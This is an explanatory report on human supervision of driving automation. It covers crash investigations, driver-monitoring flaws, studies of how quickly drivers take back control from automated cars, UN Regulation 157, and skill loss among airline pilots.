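Both crashes happened at night, when drivers do not expect a stopped car in a traffic lane. But in each case, the driver of a car ahead noticed the obstruction and swerved around it. In San Antonio, that driver controlled her own speed because her car had no cruise control. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and start to avoid it. In Philadelphia, this depended partly on speed, because at 45 mph the driver would have had nearly eight seconds to do so.

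The cars' automatic emergency braking was on in both crashes, but it acts only when radar and camera data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of sensors to identify a stationary vehicle confidently at high speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact. The driver was therefore the only protection in the conditions where people are least prepared for a stopped car. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watching brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one.

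### What the camera counted as attention

BlueCruise starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. After five seconds it gives a warning, usually a message and a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more insistent, and the car finally slows to about 6 mph or stops.

The first flaw the NTSB found was that looking ahead for 0.2 seconds normally reset this timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. At 74.7 mph, the car travels more than 500 feet between glances.

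The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his glances at the screen exceeded the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines allow, so a two-second limit on each glance would not have flagged him either.

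His forward glances were also too short to be useful. In a simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers met a hazard just after looking back at the road. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond and crashed more often, while those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

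The second flaw was that the system could classify a driver looking at a phone as looking at the road. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen, but a still image from two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical car and asked him to look at a phone held there, and the system consistently classified him as looking at the road. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

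Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets stricter criteria for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or whose glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a continuous two-second look at the road resets the count. The car must also detect a phone held against the upper part of the steering wheel.

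These criteria would have given the San Antonio driver earlier warnings, but perhaps not one in his last few seconds. He had about three unrecorded seconds between the second alert and the glances listed above. If he looked at the road for two of them, the count would have restarted and reached only about four seconds by the time he hit the Honda. Two alerts in half a minute had also failed to keep his attention on the road, and an alert that stops when the driver glances up mostly teaches drivers to glance up rather than to keep watching.

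### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It asked Ford to make the same changes to its new vehicles. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, since drivers could switch it off, and to tighten a speed-limiting feature that allowed up to 20 mph above the limit. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on the whole design, including maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers engaged. One possible way to keep them engaged is to have the driver and the car share the steering.

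The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. The NTSB (2026) asked all three recipients, in letters dated 14 April 2026, to respond within 90 days. A Ford spokesperson, quoted by ArcaMax, had already stressed that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration".

That is accurate, but the NTSB was criticising the design, and a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds was working as Ford intended. The spokesperson also called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents", but only one of the two Ford drivers was drunk. In San Antonio, the drunk driver was in the stopped Honda, with a blood alcohol level about four times the legal standard. His impairment may explain why the Honda was there, but not why the Ford's driver failed to see it.

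Ford knew before the launch that people misunderstood such systems. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential company research from 2018 and 2019 in which some drivers stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings. In one trial, Ford studied General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford says it then improved the displays and alerts and has seen no sign of confusion among customers since.

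### What drivers do after a month

Crash investigations show what went wrong in a few cars, but not how drivers usually behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied usual behavior by lending people camera-equipped cars for about a month.

In the first of these studies, Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) gave some drivers a Volvo that could steer as well as control its speed. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. A later study compared two versions of Volvo's system. Drivers multitasked considerably more with the newer one, which kept steering for longer without interruption. The improved automation led to worse supervision, as the experiments on complacency would predict.

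Alexandra Mueller and colleagues (2025) lent Teslas to 14 people who had not used Autopilot before. On average, they received a warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles, and most responded within seconds. Fewer warnings escalated over the month, which could mean that drivers were becoming more attentive or learning how much they could do between warnings. The videos supported the second explanation, because drivers spent more of the time around each alert on other activities as the weeks passed.

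These studies followed small groups of volunteers who knew that cameras were recording them, so they may have behaved better than usual. The studies also cover only a few models, and distracted driving usually doesn't end in a crash. But surveys suggest that the problem is wider. In an IIHS study of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, all three groups were more likely to do other things while using the system, and they thought this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Drivers' expectations seem to depend partly on how a system is designed and sold.

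### Does Level 2 prevent crashes?

Level 2 could still reduce crashes overall if the car's steady driving made up for the driver's lapses. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW models with different combinations of features. Automatic emergency braking and similar crash-avoidance systems reduced crashes, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding Level 2 steering and speed control reduced them further.

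The cars in the study dated from the 2010s, and their systems required hands on the wheel. More importantly, the study's records show whether a car had a feature but not whether the driver was using it. If drivers switched Level 2 on for 20% of their miles, crashes were equally likely on every mile, and the system prevented a quarter of the crashes that would otherwise happen while it was on, total crashes would fall by only 5%. A change that small, in either direction, is easy to miss among differences in drivers, roads and headlights. The study is good evidence against a large benefit, but it cannot rule out a small benefit or a small harm.

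Manufacturers report much better results. Ford says that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", but the main problem is that they often don't. By the time Ford had counted half a billion miles of use, it had reported 32 crashes to regulators in which its system was suspected of being on, three of them fatal. That is 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, against about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for all driving in the United States. However, with only three fatal crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.8. BlueCruise's hands-free miles are also all on highways without junctions, which are much safer than other roads whoever is driving.

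Ford's count of crashes is probably incomplete too, because its cars did not send the company an alert when their airbags deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

Tesla's cars do send back such data, which makes Tesla look worse in official statistics. Between July 2021 and December 2025, it submitted 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. In its own safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash for every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one for every 702,000 miles nationally. But Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes many minor ones. Autopilot's miles were also mostly on highways, in fairly new cars. A fair comparison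 would use the same definition of a crash and compare similar cars and drivers on the same roads, with the system on and off. Neither company has published enough data for outsiders to make one.

Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford passed that total in the autumn of 2026. More miles will reduce statistical uncertainty, but they will not fix the comparison.

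### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also makes turns and follows a route through city streets. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in December 2026 that it had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

NHTSA has two broad investigations under way. One, opened in 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the system (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The other concerns fog, glare and dust that obscure the cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars and can lead to a recall. The agency is examining whether the system detects that its cameras are obscured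 and warns the driver in time. If it doesn't, the driver faces a silent failure, a malfunction that the system does not signal.

Reports of individual crashes reveal little. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash that killed a man on Route 55. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in federal filings. Redactions hide much of what happened. Manufacturers must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so a filing alone does not establish that the system was driving at impact or made a mistake.

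### Drivers who fall asleep

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that investigators had not independently confirmed his account. If the car's logs confirm it, the system missed a marked closure, and its monitoring either did not detect that he was asleep or failed to wake him.

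A system designed to detect either distraction or drowsiness may miss the other. The camera in Ford's BlueCruise detects only distraction. Ford has a separate feature for drowsiness, but it looks for irregular steering by the driver, so it stops working when the car takes over the steering, which is when a tired driver has the least to keep them awake.

Tesla's November update, released soon after the Fairfield crash, made camera monitoring less strict in the settings for faster driving but extended it to more drivers in hats and sunglasses, according to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla also claimed a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Suppose the old version made 25 dangerous errors over some distance and drivers caught 99% of them, leaving 0.25 uncaught. If the new version makes one such error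 over the same distance, drivers must still catch at least 75% of these errors for the car to be as safe as before, which an attentive driver might easily do but a sleeping driver could not.

The United States has no federal standard for driver monitoring. The EU has required a camera-based or similar distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, and the warning must work during both manual and assisted driving. In September 2025, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require them to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. By early December 2026, at least twelve EU countries allowed Tesla's system, but a decision for the whole EU was pending, and China had not yet given full approval.

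### A supervisor who overrode the machine

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. Condon reports that the NTSB's preliminary finding was that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), the driver said he had turned on Full Self-Driving while changing the music and then "passed out". The car's data showed no braking in the final minutes. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July. Investigators have not established why he pressed the accelerator.

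Complacency does not fit this crash well, because there is no known machine error that he failed to catch. He may have lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, mistaken it for the brake, or pressed it deliberately. A better distraction alert would not help in any of these cases. A car could ignore the accelerator when it detected that the driver was unconscious, but it would need to detect this very reliably, because an alert driver may have to accelerate out of danger when the software has stopped in the wrong place.

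## How fast and how well drivers take back control

Level 2 drivers are required to watch the road but often stop doing so. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away until the car issues a takeover request, so safety depends on how quickly they can take back control and how well they then drive.

### From the request to the first deliberate input

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h (33 metres per second) while its driver plays a game on a tablet. Two crashed cars block the lane ahead, and the car cannot steer around them, a situation engineers call a system limit. The car issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit them, and those seven seconds are the driver's time budget. The times below are illustrative, but close to those that researchers measure in simulators.

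| Time after the request | Driver | Distance to the crashed cars at unchanged speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Hears the request | 233 metres |
| 0.9 seconds | Looks at the road | 203 metres |
| 1.8 seconds | Puts hands on the wheel | 173 metres |
| 2.9 seconds | Brakes or steers deliberately | 137 metres |
| 7 seconds | Has run out of time | 0 metres |

A driver who takes over in 2.9 seconds still has to stop or change lanes, and may not regain stable control until much later. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a takeover to steer steadily again.

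Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. The international standard ends it at "the start of manual driving", which can mean two things, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026). Some researchers stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The driver in the table took 1.8 seconds by the first definition and 2.9 seconds by the second.

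The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes an experiment by Claus Marberger in which some drivers played Tetris on a mounted tablet and others listened to an audiobook. The Tetris players looked at the road about two seconds later, but the two groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched off the automation. The game would therefore look like a serious problem in a study that measured only the first glance, but not in one that measured only when drivers touched the wheel.

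### Five seconds or seven

Many later studies build on *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), an experiment in a BMW driving simulator. BMW employees rode in an automated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal an accident in their lane, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand without a warning sound.

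| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automated driving | 2.06 seconds | 3.10 seconds |
| First deliberate steering, after automated driving | 2.27 seconds | 3.65 seconds |
| Peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers with less time reacted faster but drove worse. They braked more often instead of steering around the accident, checked their mirrors and blind spots less, and in a few cases stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they didn't need to. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The simulated middle lane was empty, so the missed checks caused no collisions.

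The study was small, with usable data from 28 drivers who took over from automation and 13 who drove by hand. Peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the five-second and seven-second groups, but both differed significantly from the manual drivers. After their first input, drivers with the seven-second budget had more time left than the manual drivers with five seconds, yet they braked or swerved about twice as hard, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been away from the driving task.

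### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times in the analysis averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

They compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what causes these differences. The table gives the average change in takeover time.

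| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 seconds |
| Receiving a request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
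| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

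The largest increase in takeover time in the table comes from a longer time budget. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because there was no hurry. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took between 2.1 and 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure. A long takeover time may therefore mean that a driver can't respond quickly, or that the driver is sensibly checking the mirrors first.

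The average takeover times probably underestimate how long drivers would take on the road. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and people are about a second faster the second time. An owner of a Level 3 car might go months between urgent requests, so each one would be more like a first trial than a repeated one. Researchers also left out participants who never responded, because they had no takeover time to include in the mean. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes come from extreme cases and not from the average driver.

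### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and the on-road times at first look much shorter. Francesca Favarò and colleagues compiled data on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint used that data to calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The manufacturers' own means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

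But these figures come from road tests, and companies pay test drivers to watch the road with their hands ready, as Uber did. The data therefore apply more to attentive supervisors than to Level 3 drivers, who may be reading. They also exclude cases like Vasquez's, in which the driver took over too late to prevent the crash.

Distracted people have taken longer to take back control in studies on real roads than in the average simulator study. Marberger's team told participants that a car was driving itself, but a hidden person was driving it. Jarosch and colleagues report that people in this study who were searching through a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds to take over, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those who had not turned around. People reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds, compared with 3.5 for those playing Tetris on a mounted screen. None of these takeovers was urgent,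 and the lack of urgency would have made them slower.

The gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds doesn't show that simulators exaggerate the problem. In the meta-analysis, simulator realism did not predict takeover time once other factors were taken into account. Simulators could still distort the results, for example if people react more slowly because they know they cannot be hurt. Simulator studies are better evidence that holding a phone slows drivers down than that the delay is exactly 1.33 seconds.

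### Measuring how well drivers take over

Takeover quality means how safely and smoothly the person drives after resuming control. Three kinds of measurement are common.

- **Minimum time to collision.** Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 30 metres from a stopped lorry and travelling at 15 metres per second has two seconds. Researchers record the lowest value during the takeover, so a higher minimum means a wider margin.
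- **Peak acceleration.** This is the hardest braking or swerving during the takeover. Gold's team combined the two as √(braking² + sideways²), because the tyres have to supply both at once. On a dry road they start to lose grip at around 10 m/s², so drivers who averaged 6.8 had used up much of what was available.
- **Lane deviation.** This is how far the car strays from the middle of its lane, or how much its position varies.

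These measurements can conflict. A driver who brakes as hard as possible scores well on minimum time to collision but badly on peak acceleration, and may be hit from behind. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in the literature and no agreed way to combine them, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions from similar driving.

Takeover time often does not reveal these problems. Jonas Radlmayr and colleagues compared drivers doing a visual search task with drivers doing a memory task and drivers doing neither. Their takeover times did not differ significantly, but the visual task led to more collisions. In another experiment, drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news took over about as quickly as drivers with no task, but kept to their lane less well. Drivers can return their hands and feet to the controls almost by reflex, before they understand what is on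 the road.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, looked separately for the causes of takeover speed and quality. In a simulator, 57 drivers took over with a seven-second time budget in nine combinations of traffic and memory tasks, which gave 466 usable takeovers. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions. Quality depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus the demands of the situation. This suggests that a better alarm can speed up a takeover without making it safer if the driver is overloaded after taking control. However, each session began only 30 to 60 seconds before the takeover request, so these drivers had little time to stop paying attention to the road.

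### How much time is enough

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds, partly because Gold's team did. Liang, Calvert and van Lint found recommendations between 5 and 15 seconds and proposed a way to think about them. They divide the time budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre plus a margin for error. Across the usable studies, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the time budget falls after the driver's first input.

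They also propose that the outcome follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the driver panics or crashes. With a longer budget, the driver has time to look around and choose a manoeuvre, and the outcome improves. Past some point the outcome slowly gets worse, because the driver may take a very early request for a false alarm or find the procedure tedious.

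The evidence is good for the rising side of the curve but much weaker for the falling side. According to the review, safety stays high on the falling side, and the decline comes mainly from comfort and efficiency. Where the curve peaks therefore depends on how much weight a researcher gives to convenience, and a regulator concerned only with crashes might find no peak that matters. In one study, older people preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. The review presents the curve as a proposal to be tested, and recommends simulator experiments with budgets from very short to excessively long.

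The average buffer of six seconds may mostly reflect which time budgets researchers happened to test. Of the 11 studies the review lists with their recommended budgets, eight recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one. Finding that seven seconds is better than four doesn't show that seven is enough.

A single time budget for taking back control can't suit every situation. In one experiment, seven seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. This is one reason Liang, Calvert and van Lint want cars to adjust the budget to the driver and the road.

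### The slowest drivers

An average takeover time says little about how many drivers run out of time. The distribution of takeover times is skewed, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a minority taking much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose, purely for illustration, that takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The bell curve of the logarithms then has

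σ = √ln(1 + 1.5²/3²) ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

where μ is its centre and σ its standard deviation. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which lies (1.946 − 0.987) / 0.472 ≈ 2.03 standard deviations above the centre. About 2.1% of drivers are slower than that and miss a seven-second budget. The same calculation for a ten-second budget gives 2.78 standard deviations, or about 0.27% of drivers.

At 120 km/h, the average driver in this example travels 100 metres before responding. Increasing the time budget from seven to ten seconds reduces late responses from one in 47 to one in 370, but the car travels 333 metres in that time instead of 233, so its sensors need about 100 metres more range.

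A driver who first brakes 6.9 seconds after the takeover request is within the seven-second budget but too late to avoid the obstacle. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², a car needs 69 metres to stop from 120 km/h, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The driver therefore has to start braking within 4.9 seconds of the request. About 10% of drivers in this example would be too late, compared with about 1.1% if the budget were ten seconds.

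These figures are very sensitive to the spread. If the standard deviation were 2 seconds instead of 1.5, with the same mean, about 4.5% of drivers would miss the seven-second budget and 1.1% would miss the ten-second one, the latter four times as many as before. A study with 30 volunteers cannot measure this part of the distribution, because it would probably include none of the one-in-370 cases. A curve fitted to alert volunteers also leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep.

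### What UN Regulation 157 requires

If some drivers will always be late to take back control, the car needs a fallback for when they don't respond. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the international rules for approving automated lane keeping systems, takes this approach. These systems steer and control speed within a lane without the driver's attention, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. *ALKS*, a web page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes the original version, which was limited to 60 km/h, as mainly a traffic jam assistant. The amended version allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

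The regulation calls the takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. It must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure that prevents it from meeting the rules.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and may slow down. It must suspend any film or game on its own screens. If the driver hasn't responded, it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. After at least ten seconds with no response, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may start this manoeuvre sooner only if the car or the system has a severe failure.

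The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over. The driver may have less time than that before reaching an obstacle, because the car may detect it late. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake, as hard as it can if necessary, or swerve if that is safe, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

For a planned event such as an exit, the rule would require a car travelling at 130 km/h to request a takeover more than half a kilometre ahead, because the car covers 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 metres while stopping at 4 m/s². At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

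A second set of rules is meant to keep the driver reachable. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. It needs at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it makes a transition demand. Before handing over control in response to a demand, the car must generally detect that the driver is holding the wheel. If the driver has not steered, braked or accelerated, it must also confirm that they are attentive. These checks should stop a half-awake driver from cancelling the system by grabbing the wheel, but they cannot confirm that the driver understands the traffic.

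Under these rules, if a driver takes over too late, the car usually stops instead of crashing. This is much better than a system that simply switches off, but a car that cannot change lanes may stop in its current lane, where another car could hit it. The two BlueCruise crashes in 2024 happened when drivers failed to see stationary cars on a highway at night. Because of this risk, the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

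### Level 3 cars on sale

Few people have owned a Level 3 car. Honda was the first to offer one, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021 with a system for slow motorway traffic. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. It also offered the system in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph. BMW followed with a 60 km/h system for its 7 Series in 2024. In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two Level 3 models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for trials on specified roads.

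In early 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the updated S-Class, reportedly because demand was weak and the system was expensive. It shifted its focus to Level 2 driving in cities, which is cheaper to offer because the driver remains responsible for noticing what the system misses. Because Drive Pilot was used at low speeds and in few cars, there is little evidence about how ordinary owners respond to real takeover requests at 120 km/h after months of uneventful use.

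### Failures without a request

Time budgets assume that the car detects when the driver needs to take over. In a silent failure it doesn't, so the driver has to notice the problem from the road or the car's movement. Regulation 157 requires the system to check itself continuously, but the system can issue a transition demand only for a fault or hazard that it detects.

The meta-analysis offers some indirect evidence. Within the same study, drivers took 0.58 seconds longer on average without a request to take over than with one. Across studies, however, the 34 conditions without a request averaged 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 for the others. This is probably because most studies without requests were of Level 2, in which participants were supposed to be watching. Both comparisons omit drivers who never responded, who are the main concern when there is no request.

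Callum Mole and colleagues (2020) studied silent steering failures in a simulator. Drivers responded later when the failure was gentler and when they were also doing a mental task. The researchers' model, fitted to these responses, predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A gentle failure leaves more time to respond but is harder to notice. Drivers in Victor's test-track study hit an obstacle while looking straight at it, so seeing the hazard may not be enough either.

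Level 3 drivers are in a worse position because the rules allow them to look away. Apart from obvious faults such as a burst tyre, nobody is watching for errors that the car misses. The car's designers therefore have to make such errors extremely rare, and they cannot use experiments on human reaction times to check whether they have succeeded.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

A takeover request that comes too late can be nearly as useless as no request. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and its three occupants died. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic onto the other side. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system.

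According to a timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car had been travelling at 116 km/h. About 16 minutes before the crash, it warned the driver about inattention, and about eight minutes before, it warned that the driver's hands were off the wheel. It then warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. About a second later, the driver took control, steering and pressing the brake pedal about a third of the way. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the obstacle warning, at about 97 km/h.

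This is the manufacturer's account, not an investigator's finding. If it is right, the driver responded faster than the average participant in the meta-analysis but still too late to avoid the crash. At 116 km/h, a warning two seconds before impact leaves about 64 metres, and a driver who takes one second to respond travels half that distance before braking. Even with full braking at 8 m/s² from then on, the car would have hit the barrier at about 82 km/h. If the warning had come four seconds before impact, the driver would have had about 97 metres left after responding, and the same braking could have stopped the car in 65.

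Whether the driver could have stopped therefore depends on the two seconds of uncertainty in Xiaomi's timeline. Xiaomi also said that the automatic emergency braking on this version of the car did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so the driver was the only protection against a common kind of roadworks closure. An attentive driver might have seen the closure well before the car did. To judge that, investigators would need to know how far away the signs and cones were visible and where the driver was looking in the seconds before the warning.

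## How supervisors lose the skill to intervene

The Xiaomi driver in Anhui may have had too little time. Supervisors with plenty of time can still fail if they can no longer do the work the machine has been doing. Bainbridge expected this in 1983, and researchers have since looked for such losses in pilots, doctors and programmers. Their findings depend heavily on which skill they measured.

### Decay, absence and lost confidence

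Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use, so it only affects people who once had the ability. A doctor who trains with detection software from the first day may never learn to search without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "never-skilling", a term it credits to Berzin and Topol. A supervisor may also keep the ability but lose confidence in it, and so leave the machine in charge for too long.

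A pilot who leaves the autopilot on in a gusty wind may be out of practice, may never have learned to fly by hand in such conditions, or may be able to but doubt it. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. The first pilot needs a refresher, the second needs a full course, and the third mostly needs to find out that they can still do it. An examiner could distinguish them by testing the pilot's manual flying and comparing the score with an earlier one and with the pilot's own prediction.

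There is less evidence about confidence than about ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes an experiment that randomly assigned 354 people to do fraction problems with or without an AI assistant. On later problems without help, those who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily. They may have lost confidence or just got used to quick answers. An experiment with fractions is also weak evidence about an expert who has relied on a machine for years.

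### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the dials and move the controls well, but they had become much worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising that something was abnormal.

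Airline pilots leave much of their flying to automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines could fly without it. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience. In a NASA simulator, they flew to an unfamiliar airport using different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out their requests but gave no advice.

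Only two of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance bars off, yet the group mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot on, and in five of 48 when flying by hand without the guidance bars. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate decline. The researchers had no scores from before these pilots moved to automated aircraft, so they could show that the pilots' hand-flying was adequate but not that it was as good as before.

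The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All but one still knew how to tune the beacons and fly to them. But four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no errors of this kind in the whole exercise. The others lost track of where the aircraft was or what came next, both of which the computer normally works out for them.

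The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults and introduced three faults.

| Hidden fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
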